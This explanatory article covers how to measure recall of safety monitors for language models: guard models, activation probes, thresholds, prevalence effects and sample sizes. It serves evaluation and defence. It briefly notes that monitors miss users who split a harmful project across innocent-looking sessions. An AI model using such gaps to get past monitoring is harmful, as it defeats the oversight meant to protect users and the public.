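# Recall as a metric for LLM safety monitors: estimation and benchmark design

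## What a safety monitor does and how recall is defined

A safety monitor is a system that reads what users ask a language model, or what the model answers, and flags harmful content. Companies run monitors alongside a model because users keep finding prompts that get past its training to refuse harmful requests. The operator can set the system to respond to a flag by blocking the answer, sending the conversation to a slower check or a human reviewer, or simply logging it.

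Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. If 100 conversations contain harmful content and the monitor flags 80 of them, its recall is 80%. The same monitor can have quite different recall depending on how readily it flags, what counts as one case, and whether the harm must be in the request or in the answer.

### Kinds of monitor

Many monitors are guard models, which are language models that a developer has trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guard models and moderation services, including Meta's Llama Guard series and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety. Training makes a guard model rely on its developer's list of harms. For example, Llama Guard 4 classifies every input by its own harm categories unless the user overrides them in the prompt (*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, 2026).

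A developer can also build a safety monitor by giving a language model a written policy and asking it to judge content against that policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model fine-tuned for this job, which can classify user messages, answers or full chats. To change the policy, the developer rewrites the text. A traditional classifier has to be retrained because it learns the boundary from thousands of labelled examples. The prompted model is slower and needs more computing power, and OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better.

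An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the numbers the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. Since the model has already computed them, the probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, reported probes that performed comparably to prompted Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A probe can also give a new score after each token, so it can raise a flag in the middle of an answer. It needs access to the model's internals, so anyone who can only send requests to someone else's model can't use one.

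Operators often combine the types. In the two-stage design that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe classifies cases it scores very low or very high, and a prompted language model classifies the rest. Passing about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the error bars were wide. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also found that probes work as a first stage.

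Monitors also differ in what they read. The probes in the Gemini study read only the user's input. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard for prompts followed by a separate guard for answers. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave their monitors the request and the response together. When the monitored model is an agent, meaning it works through many steps with tools, the monitor may read the whole history at every step or only the latest message.

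### The metrics on one set of 1,000 cases

Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 125. Each case falls into one of four cells.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives, TP) | 45 (false positives, FP) | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 855 (true negatives, TN) | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the usual metrics are ratios of these four counts.

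| Metric | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 45 / 900 = 5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 125 = 64% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 935 / 1,000 = 93.5% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.71 |

Recall and miss rate add up to one. Recall is also called the true positive rate, sensitivity, detection rate or catch rate, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) uses the statistical term "power". Precision is the fraction of flagged cases that are actually harmful. Of the 125 cases flagged here, 45 are harmless.

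Accuracy is the least useful of the six when harm is rare. *Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021) gives the example of terrorist propaganda, which is such a tiny part of social media content that a program labeling everything "not extreme" can be right at least 99.9% of the time. In the test set above, a monitor that never flags anything would have 90% accuracy.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, avoids that problem. But it still changes with prevalence, the share of harmful cases in the test set, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) omits it. Kang and colleagues report F1 alongside recall and the false-positive rate.

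### The threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a case counts as flagged. Lowering the threshold can only add flags. Some of the new flags fall on harmful cases and some on harmless ones, so recall and the false-positive rate rise together. With invented but plausible numbers, the same monitor on the same 1,000 cases might give:

| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
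|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 55 | 9 | 55% | 1% | 86% | 94.6% | 0.67 |
| Middle | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% | 93.5% | 0.71 |
| Low | 92 | 135 | 92% | 15% | 41% | 85.7% | 0.56 |
| Flags everything | 100 | 900 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% | 0.18 |

The monitor is the same in every row. Accuracy is best at the high threshold, where the monitor misses 45 of the 100 harmful cases.

The effect is just as large in real systems. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI, and compared it with general-purpose language models that read the text. They tested the monitors on traces, which are full records of an agent's session, divided into chunks that each hold one request, action or explanation. They set each monitor's threshold twice, to flag at most 1% or at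 most 5% of harmless traces in a validation set. The probe's recall on harmful chunks was 65.0% with the 1% limit and 93.1% with the 5% limit.

The ranking of monitors can depend on the false positive limit. When monitors could flag at most 1% of harmless traces, the text monitor GLM-5.3 Flash caught 36.8% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 27.7%. At a 5% limit, Kimi K3 caught 72.7% and GLM-5.3 Flash caught 60.6%. Kimi K3 did worse at the 1% limit partly because its scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, so many cases tie. Lowering its threshold to the next score would have exceeded the limit, so it flagged 23 of the 3,846 harmless validation traces, while the probe flagged 38.

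Recall at a fixed false-positive rate handles the trade-off between recall and false positives by fixing the false-positive rate and measuring recall at that rate. The tester runs the monitor on a pool of harmless cases and sets the threshold so that the chosen share of them score above it. For a rate of 1% and a pool of 10,000 cases, that share is 100 cases. The tester then counts how many harmful cases score above the same threshold. If the pool is small, the false-positive rate on future cases may be higher than the rate in the pool. Schirmer and colleagues use a correction that keeps the expected rate under the limit. With 1,000 harmless cases and a limit of 1%, it allows 9 false positives instead of 10. The guarantee holds only if the pool comes from the same distribution as the traffic.

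A threshold set to flag 5% of harmless traces often flags a different share on other data. With thresholds fixed at the 5% setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 5.4% of harmless traces in their main test set, 0.56% of harmless sessions in a separate collection of coding work, and about 19% of harmless traces from the red-teaming company Gray Swan (a small sample, with a standard error near 9 points). A recall figure "at 5%" therefore applies only to a particular pool of benign data.

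AUROC summarises a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Its weakness is that most of the area lies at false-positive rates no operator would accept. On a set of single cybersecurity requests, the probe from Reflection AI had the highest AUROC of the monitors tested, 0.962, but all three text monitors beat it on a partial version that counts only false-positive rates up to 10%.

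AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence of harmful cases, which is 0.10 in the test set of 1,000 and much lower where harm is rarer. Like the area under the ROC curve, AUPRC requires a score for every case. Kang and colleagues did not use it because many commercial guards return only a verdict.

### What counts as one case

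A tester can count messages, responses, conversations or accounts, and each choice gives recall a different denominator. Reflection AI's test set has 25,004 harmful chunks in 2,828 harmful traces, nearly nine per trace. A trace counts as caught when the monitor flags any chunk in it. A monitor that flagged exactly one harmful chunk in every harmful trace would have a trace recall of 100% and a chunk recall of 11%.

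The measured gaps between chunk and trace recall are smaller but still wide. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 65.0% of harmful chunks and 80.2% of harmful traces, while Kimi K3 caught 27.7% and 64.9%. Comparing the probe's chunk recall with Kimi K3's trace recall would make the two monitors appear to perform about equally.

The false positive rate also depends on the unit. At the same thresholds, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless traces and 10.8% of harmless chunks. The chunk rate was higher mostly because the probe often flagged harmless chunks inside harmful traces. Alfano and colleagues reviewed these chunks by hand and thought many contained harm that the labelling model had missed.

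Recall per conversation also ignores timing. Pramod and colleagues sort flags into those raised too early, those raised between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal, and those raised too late. The ordinary metric counts all three as detections, although a flag raised after an agent has sent out stolen data is too late to prevent the harm. Measuring recall this way can also miss harm that is visible only across several conversations. *Magnet* (2026) describes users who split a harmful project into innocent-looking tasks across separate sessions, so only the account as a whole would count as harmful.

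### Harmful requests and harmful outputs

When a model refuses a harmful request, it produces no harmful output, so recall on requests has a different and usually much larger denominator than recall on outputs. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested about 6,000 prompts on seven open-weight models and collected 41,944 prompt-response pairs. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts as malicious, but a language model acting as judge rated only 1,535 of the responses (3.66%) as harmful.

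By those numbers, a monitor could flag 93% of the pairs with a malicious prompt and still miss every harmful output. That is an extreme case, and the gap is partly due to two of the four sources using "malicious" to mean an attempt to override the model's instructions, which need not ask for anything dangerous. Human labels still support the basic finding. On a sample of 1,050 pairs, two human annotators agreed with the judge more than 92% of the time, while their labels matched the prompt labels only 57% to 61% of the time.

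Monitors tend to detect harmful requests better than harmful responses. At the 5% setting in the Reflection AI tests, GLM-5.3 Flash caught 80.4% of harmful requests but only 52.1% of the chunks in which the model gave harmful help. The probe's recall was nearly the same on both, at 94.7% and 92.4%. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports 90.5% recall for its prompt guard at a false-positive rate of 4.3%. It also finds that responses are harder to classify than prompts on all three benchmarks that label both.

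A guard model may misclassify a response because of the prompt. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, tested guards on all four pairings of safe or harmful prompts with safe or harmful responses, and found that they were more likely to flag a response when the prompt was harmful, whatever the response contained. If every harmful prompt in a test set is paired with a harmful response, a guard with this bias appears to have good recall on responses.

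Benchmarks do not always make clear which kind of recall they measure. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that in datasets of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), a positive label sometimes means that the user attempted a jailbreak and sometimes that the model complied.

### Why recall comes first, and why it cannot stand alone

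The argument for recall as the main safety metric is that a miss lets harm through, whereas a false positive annoys a user or wastes a reviewer's time. Yang and colleagues therefore call a low miss rate essential in safety-critical settings. Recall matters even more in the first stage of a two-stage system, because a harmful request that this stage passes as safe never reaches the second. If the first stage has a recall of 90%, the whole system's recall cannot exceed 90%, however good the second model is. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall as the first stage for biology and self-harm, and a slower reasoning model reviews what they flag.

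A monitor can achieve perfect recall by flagging everything. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports a test in which one classifier, at its fixed threshold, flagged every conversation. Its miss rate was zero, its false-positive rate was 100%, and its accuracy was 63.39%, which is the share of harmful conversations in that test set. A better method missed 4.23% of the harmful conversations and flagged 21.95% of the harmless ones, but it would rank below the first classifier on recall alone.

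A monitor with higher recall can still be less useful. When Mishra and colleagues used the guard model WildGuard to predict harmful responses from the prompt alone, its recall was 84% and its precision 6%. When the model was also given the response, recall fell to 74% and precision rose to 50%. Few operators would prefer the prompt-only version, which raises about sixteen false flags for every correct one.

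False positives also matter because a service will switch off a monitor that interrupts too many ordinary users. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini, gave false positives on ordinary traffic the most weight when they chose thresholds. Pramod and colleagues define the goal as catching as much harm as possible while flagging no more than a set share of harmless cases. That seems the right way to prioritize recall, and it means a recall figure is incomplete without the false-positive rate.

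Reviewers can measure a monitor's precision by checking only what it flagged, but recall also requires the number of harmful cases it missed, which are unlabelled in the rest of the traffic. Shenkman and colleagues describe the same problem in social media moderation, where a filter's real effect may be impossible to measure without knowing everything it failed to catch. On a benchmark, the total number of harmful cases is known only because someone chose and labelled them. Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can list every harmful intent in advance, so benchmark results probably overstate safety in use. To estimate recall in deployment, an operator has to label a sample of unflagged traffic, and when harm is rare, most of that sample will be harmless.

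## How the share of harmful cases in a test set changes each metric

A random sample of traffic contains few harmful cases, so people who build test sets usually add more. Of the test sets discussed below, one is 20% harmful, another is 44%, and a third contains no harmless cases. Precision, F1 and accuracy all depend on the share of harmful cases, while recall is independent of it only under conditions that test sets often fail to meet.

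### The same monitor at three prevalences

Suppose a monitor with recall r and false-positive rate f reads N cases, and a share p of them is harmful. It flags rpN of the harmful cases and f(1 − p)N of the harmless ones. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, derive the same formula from Bayes' theorem. For a monitor with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, it gives:

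| Prevalence | Correct flags per 100,000 cases | False flags per 100,000 cases | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 94.50% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 950 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 98.55% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 98.99% |

The monitor's error rates are the same in every row. But at a prevalence of 0.1%, there are 999 harmless cases for each harmful one, so a 1% false-positive rate produces eleven false flags for every correct one. For half of its flags to be correct at this prevalence, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%. Simulations in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) also show that precision changes most when prevalence is low.

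F1 falls as harmful cases become rarer because it is calculated from precision and recall, and precision falls. Prevalence can also change which of two monitors has the higher F1. Brabec and colleagues use a hypothetical classifier with a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.001. At 50% prevalence its F1 is 0.75, well below the 0.94 of the monitor in the table. At 0.1% its F1 is 0.46, while the table monitor's is 0.15. The ranking changes at a prevalence of about 1.7%, so when F1 is reported from a single test set, the prevalence in that set determines which monitor scores higher. Brabec and colleagues suggest plotting F1 against prevalence instead.

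*Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* gives accuracy as (recall − specificity) × prevalence + specificity, where specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. Accuracy rises with prevalence if recall is higher than specificity, and falls if it is lower. In the table, recall is 0.90 and specificity is 0.99, so accuracy rises as harmful cases get rarer, while precision falls sharply. At the prevalence in the last row, a monitor that never flags anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.9%.

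If recall and specificity are equal, accuracy does not depend on the share of harmful cases. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give an example with 20 cases where recall and specificity are both 0.6. When the number of positive cases falls from 10 to 5, accuracy stays at 0.6, but precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33.

The AUPRC of random guessing equals the prevalence, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance on a balanced set but is 500 times the chance score at a prevalence of 0.1%. Prevalence can also change how classifiers rank by AUPRC. Brabec and colleagues show two classifiers whose ranking at 10% prevalence is reversed at 0.1%. AUROC doesn't change with prevalence, since it uses only recall and the false-positive rate.

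### When recall does not depend on prevalence

Recall is calculated only from harmful cases, so adding or removing harmless cases does not change it, as long as the threshold and the mix of harmful cases stay the same and the monitor scores each case separately. Under the same threshold and scoring conditions, adding or removing harmful cases does not change the false-positive rate if the mix of harmless cases stays the same. Brabec and colleagues assume in their model that the mix within each class is fixed and only the proportion between the two classes varies.

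In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) provide data for checking this. They showed Llama 3 8B single sentences from a set of 119,675 online comments, 10.8% of them toxic, and asked whether each was toxic. Recall was 98.4% and precision was 28.4%. They then removed harmless sentences until the two classes were equal in size. Recall barely changed, at 98.0%, but precision rose to 76.4%, close to the 76.6% that the formula predicts from the results on the full set.

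### Thresholds tuned for F1 or precision

Many developers choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on their test set. That threshold depends on prevalence, and recall then depends on prevalence as well. Here are the four thresholds of the invented monitor from the previous section, with the F1 that each would have at four prevalences:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 at 1% | F1 at 10% | F1 at 50% | F1 at 97% |
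|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 55% | 1% | **0.43** | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 0.24 | **0.71** | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Low | 92% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.56 | **0.89** | 0.96 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.67 | **0.98** |

A developer who picks the threshold with the best F1 in each column would report a recall of 55%, 80%, 92% or 100% for the same monitor. A precision target has a similar effect. If the developer wants the highest recall with at least 80% precision, the low threshold qualifies on the balanced set, only the high one qualifies at 10% prevalence, and none of the four qualifies at 1%.

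The case in the last column has happened in practice. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a Polish safety classifier with five categories of harm. They tuned it on a benchmark called Gadzi Język, where 505 of the 520 prompts count as "crime" and none is safe. They got the best F1 by rescaling the model's scores and setting the crime threshold to 0.025. With those settings, the classifier flagged 100% of safe text. When they retuned the model on 4,522 texts, 1,741 of them safe, it flagged 5.5% of held-out safe texts, but its F1 on Gadzi Język, averaged over the five categories, dropped from 0.70 to 0.50.

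A high F1 on the test portion of Gadzi Język does not show that a classifier works well. Górski and colleagues point out that a program that always answers "crime" scores 0.910 on their test portion when all category decisions are pooled. Their tuned classifier scored 0.929, and Bielik Guard, a rival Polish classifier tuned on the same data, scored 0.903.

*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off. The first version was too sensitive to crime-related content, so the team corrected the threshold. For the smaller model, recall on the Gadzi Język benchmark fell from 70.2% to 55.7% and F1 from 0.82 to 0.71. The old threshold therefore looks better on the benchmark, but on 3,000 random prompts from real users, the new one raised precision from 67% to 78% and cut the false-positive rate from 1.20% to 0.63%.

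Recall at a fixed false-positive rate avoids this problem, because only harmless cases determine the threshold.

### Adding harmful cases changes the mix

Testers take the extra harmful cases in an enriched test set from red-teaming exercises, older datasets or a language model's output, and these are rarely the same kinds of case that occur in traffic. Overall recall is the average of the recall on each type of harmful case, weighted by how common the type is, so a different mix of types gives a different recall.

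In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's results, Qwen2.5 7B had a recall of 70.5% on the full hate speech dataset and 78.8% on the balanced one, a difference they do not discuss. Removing harmless sentences cannot raise recall, so the balanced set must differ in some other way. In the full dataset, 87% of the hateful sentences are implicit, meaning that they express hostility without openly abusive words. The model caught 68.6% of implicit sentences and 88.5% of explicit ones. Weighting these rates by the original mix gives 71%, and weighting them equally gives 79%. Most likely the balanced set had about as many explicit sentences as implicit ones, which raised recall by eight points with no change to the model. A tester who has measured recall for each type separately can correct for such a shift by reweighting the types to match traffic.

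Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains it for diseases such as diabetes, where doctors set a cutoff on a continuous scale. Tests make most of their errors on people close to the cutoff. In a simulated population with a single bell-shaped distribution, 20% of whom were ill, the test had a sensitivity, or recall, of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In a second simulation with the same prevalence, the ill and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, and the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%.

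Harm in conversations varies in degree. A benchmark that combines only blatant red-team prompts and everyday small talk leaves out borderline harmful and harmless cases, so it probably makes a monitor look better than it is.

Changing p in the formula does not fix this. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. One study compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. At the 10% prevalence in the doctor's practice, the formula gives a precision of 78%. A second study tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which gives a precision of only 50% at the same prevalence. A doctor who relied on the first study would therefore greatly overestimate the test's precision, even after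 correcting for prevalence.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review in which about a third of 23 meta-analyses of medical tests showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. For safety monitors, the false-positive rate seems especially unstable. With unchanged thresholds, Górski and colleagues' classifier flagged 5.5% of safe text, 10% of the harmless cases in a cyberbullying benchmark and 86% of those in a set of social media posts. The posts labeled harmless in that last set were those that moderators had left online, and many are full of profanity.

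### Training on balanced data

The harmful share of the training data can affect recall too, since a model trained on as many harmful as harmless examples may flag more readily. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 8B to screen Taiwanese prompts. They varied the share of unsafe prompts in the training data and compared the resulting models on the same 665 held-out prompts, 20% of them unsafe. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages they report.

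| Training data | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,267 prompts, 7.2% unsafe | 94.0% (125 of 133) | 0.2% (1 of 532) | 99.2% | 0.965 |
| 2,336 prompts, 50% unsafe | 96.2% (128 of 133) | 0.9% (5 of 532) | 96.2% | 0.962 |

The model trained on balanced data caught three more unsafe prompts than the model trained on unbalanced data, and wrongly flagged four more safe ones. This is the expected direction, but the evidence is weak. The researchers balanced the training set by leaving out safe prompts, which reduced it to a seventh of the size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance. Both models also used their default threshold, and a lower threshold for the model trained on unbalanced data might have closed the gap in recall.

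The two models look equally good by F1 on the test set, but they would not at a lower prevalence. When 1% of prompts are unsafe, the formula gives a precision of 83% for the first model and 51% for the second. However, the 83% is based on a single false positive in the test set, and a second would lower it to 72%.

Judging by the sources Chu and colleagues used, unsafe prompts are probably much rarer than 7.2%, the share they describe as the natural distribution, in line with an earlier dataset of real conversations. Out of 21,012 distinct prompts to a Taiwanese assistant, automatic screening picked 930 for human annotators, who found 48 unsafe. That is 0.2% of the total, not counting any that the screening missed. Nearly all the other unsafe examples came from a bulletin board or from a language model that rewrote safe prompts into unsafe ones.

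### Monitors that read many items at once

A monitor that reads a long conversation or a batch of messages at once may respond to how much of that input is harmful. In this case, the relevant share is the harmful share of a single input, not of the test set.

In their main experiment, Ghorbanpour and Fraser mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random into a numbered list and asked a model for the numbers of the harmful ones. They varied the harmful share (5%, 10%, 25% or 50%) and the length (600 to 6,000 tokens). They ran each setting 128 times with new sentences, for three kinds of harm (hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments) and three models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B).

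Recall and precision both rose with the harmful share at every length. In a separate experiment, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences constant and added harmless ones. Recall fell as the list grew. Given a list, the models flagged a share of sentences close to the true share, but when they judged sentences one at a time, they flagged far too many. Llama 3, for example, flagged 37% of the online comments when 11% were toxic. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps the model estimate how many sentences are harmful but doesn't provide enough evidence to tell which ones.

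The three models are small and date from 2024, and a random list of sentences is not much like a conversation. Current monitors may be less sensitive to dilution. Still, if an agent monitor will have to find one harmful step among hundreds when in use, the experiment is a reason not to test it only on transcripts where half the steps are harmful.

### Balanced and realistic test sets

People build balanced test sets because they take less labeling to measure recall. A balanced set of 1,000 cases contains 500 harmful ones, while finding 500 in random traffic with a prevalence of 0.1% would require labeling about 500,000 cases. The extra harmful cases only improve the recall estimate if they are new. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) rebalances public test sets by repeating cases of the rarer label, which changes F1 but gives no additional evidence about recall.

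A realistic test set shows how much work the monitor will create for reviewers. Wróbel and colleagues ran seven models on 3,000 random prompts and had annotators check every prompt that any model flagged, judging each model by its own list of harms. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged about 323 prompts, of which 44 were harmful. The smaller Bielik Guard flagged about 85, of which 66 were harmful. No one labelled the remaining prompts, so the test could not measure recall. Any recall estimate would also have rested on few cases, as the annotators confirmed at most 74 harmful prompts for any one model.

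A benchmark with many harmful cases can rank monitors in the opposite order from a set of random prompts. Górski and colleagues ran several guards on a Polish benchmark that is 44% harmful. HerBERT-PL-Guard, another Polish model, had an F1 of 0.82, and Bielik Guard had 0.48. On the random prompts, Bielik Guard's precision was 78% and HerBERT-PL-Guard's was 32%. The order reversed partly because the benchmark's labels follow the list of harms that HerBERT-PL-Guard learned, but prevalence also matters a lot. HerBERT-PL-Guard's benchmark scores imply a recall of about 75% and a precision of about 89%. With the same recall and false-positive rate at a prevalence of 2%, its precision would be only 18%.

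Evaluating a monitor requires both a test set enriched with harmful cases and a sample of real traffic. The enriched set is better for measuring recall, provided that its harmful cases resemble those in traffic. The harmless cases should come from real traffic because they determine the false-positive rate, which affects precision at low prevalence.

### Recomputing precision for real traffic

With such a set, a tester can estimate precision at any prevalence. Say the set has 1,000 harmful and 20,000 harmless cases, and the monitor flags 850 of the harmful cases and 100 of the harmless ones. Recall is 85%, the false-positive rate is 0.5%, and precision on the test set is 89%. The operator then needs an estimate of real prevalence, from a labelled sample of its own traffic or from published figures such as OpenAI's for ChatGPT. If prevalence is 0.2%, the formula gives a precision of 25%. In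 a million conversations, the monitor would catch 1,700 of the 2,000 harmful ones and miss 300, and reviewers would also read 4,990 false flags.

Some testers instead discard cases until the test set has the prevalence they want. Brabec and colleagues advise against this because it throws away information. They took a set of images in which 0.1% showed a certain kind of lizard, and wanted the precision-recall curve for a prevalence of 1%. In 30 repetitions, discarding nine tenths of the other images at random gave a noticeably different curve each time. Applying the formula to the full set used all the data and gave a single curve. Discarding harmless cases without correcting for it is worse. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, warn that the reported precision is then too high, because harmless cases will be much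 more common in use.

The recomputed precision is only as accurate as the estimate of the false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, a pool of 10,000 harmless cases yields about ten false positives, so a few more or fewer change the estimate considerably. Brabec and colleagues give the example of a classifier with a recall of 60% ± 6 points and a false-positive rate of 0.1% ± 0.05 points. At a prevalence of about 0.15%, its precision could be from 34% to 66%.

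Unlabelled harmful cases in the benign pool also inflate the measured false-positive rate. If 0.1% of a pool taken from traffic is harmful, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a true false-positive rate of 0.1%, nearly half of the apparent false positives are correct flags. Testers can fix most of this error by reading the few cases in the pool that the monitor flags.

Operators can also check the result against the share of traffic that the monitor flags, which they can count without labels. In the example with a million conversations, the formula predicts 6,690 flags, or 0.67%. If the monitor flags 2% in use, at least one of the false-positive rate, the prevalence and the recall in traffic differs from the value in the calculation, and the estimated precision of 25% no longer holds.

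## Estimating recall from samples when harmful outputs are rare

To estimate a monitor's recall, an operator has to look for misses in the unflagged traffic. When harmful outputs are rare, the operator may have to label hundreds of thousands of cases to find enough misses for an estimate.

### A million outputs

Suppose a language model produces a million outputs, 1,000 of them harmful. A monitor flags 800 of the harmful outputs and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 1%, but the operator sees only the 10,790 flags and knows neither rate.

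Precision is easy to estimate. The true value is 800 / 10,790, or 7.4%. A random sample of 1,000 flagged outputs would contain about 74 harmful ones, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.9% to 9.2%. The operator could also label all 10,790 flagged outputs and count the 800 harmful ones exactly, and the calculations below assume that it does.

The 200 misses are spread over 989,210 unflagged outputs, about one in 4,950. If reviewers label 1,000 of these at random, each one stands for 989 outputs, and the possible results are:

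| Misses in the sample | Chance | Estimated misses in all traffic | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.7% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 16.5% | 989 | 45% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 1,978 | 29% |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | 2,968 or more | 21% or less |

No sample of this size can give an estimate near the true recall of 80%. The most likely result is no misses, which gives an estimate of 100%.

If a sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs contains no misses, recall could still be anywhere from about 21% to 100%, at 95% confidence. If the true share of misses among unflagged outputs is m, the chance of drawing 1,000 outputs without a miss is (1 − m)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when m is about 0.3%, so the 95% upper bound on m is about 3 in 1,000. In general, the bound after n cases without a miss is about 3/n. At 3 in 1,000, the whole traffic would contain about 2,960 misses. With 800 harmful outputs caught, recall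 would be 800 / (800 + 2,960), or about 21%.

The estimate is also too high on average. The results in the table average 90% when weighted by their probabilities. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes the same bias in document searches. In one scenario, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it leaves behind. True recall is 25%, but the estimate averages 31% if reviewers label 100 documents from each group. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive to use small samples, because a small sample is less likely to contain a miss.

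The usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is not useful when the sample contains no misses, because its width is then zero. Webber recommends a simulation instead. The evaluator starts with a weak prior for the number of relevant items in each group and updates it with the sample counts. The evaluator then draws many plausible pairs of totals, calculates recall for each pair, and reports the middle 95% of the values. For 1,000 unflagged outputs without a miss, this kind of calculation gives an interval from about 24% to almost 100%.

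Lawyers who search company files for evidence often sample 385 or 2,400 documents, because textbooks give these sample sizes margins of error of 5 and 2 percentage points, respectively. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, object that the margin for recall is several times larger. The textbook margin applies to a share of the whole sample, whereas recall is a share of only the relevant documents in it. In the million-output example, a random sample of 2,400 outputs would contain two or three harmful ones.

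### How many labels a rare rate requires

Suppose the operator wants to estimate a rate p to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence. With n random labels, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. The requirement is therefore

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.2p

and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p)/p ≈ 96 × (1 − p)/p

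For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 96,000 labels. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, use the same formula:

| Rate | Labels to be within 20% | Within 10% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 865 | 3,458 | 13,830 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,508 | 38,031 | 152,122 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95,941 | 383,762 | 1,535,047 |

When p is small, n × p is about 96, so reviewers need to find about 96 positive cases, however rare they are. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many.

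In the million-output example, the rate is 1 in 4,950, and the formula gives 475,000 labels, nearly half of the unflagged outputs. Labeling that many leaves less of the traffic unknown, and correcting for this reduces the number needed to 321,000.

The operator may not need such a precise count of misses, though. An estimate between 160 and 240 misses puts recall between 77% and 83%. An estimate within 50%, from 100 to 300 misses, takes roughly 76,000 labels and still puts recall between 73% and 89%. The higher the recall, the less a given percentage error in the number of misses matters, since misses are a smaller part of the denominator.

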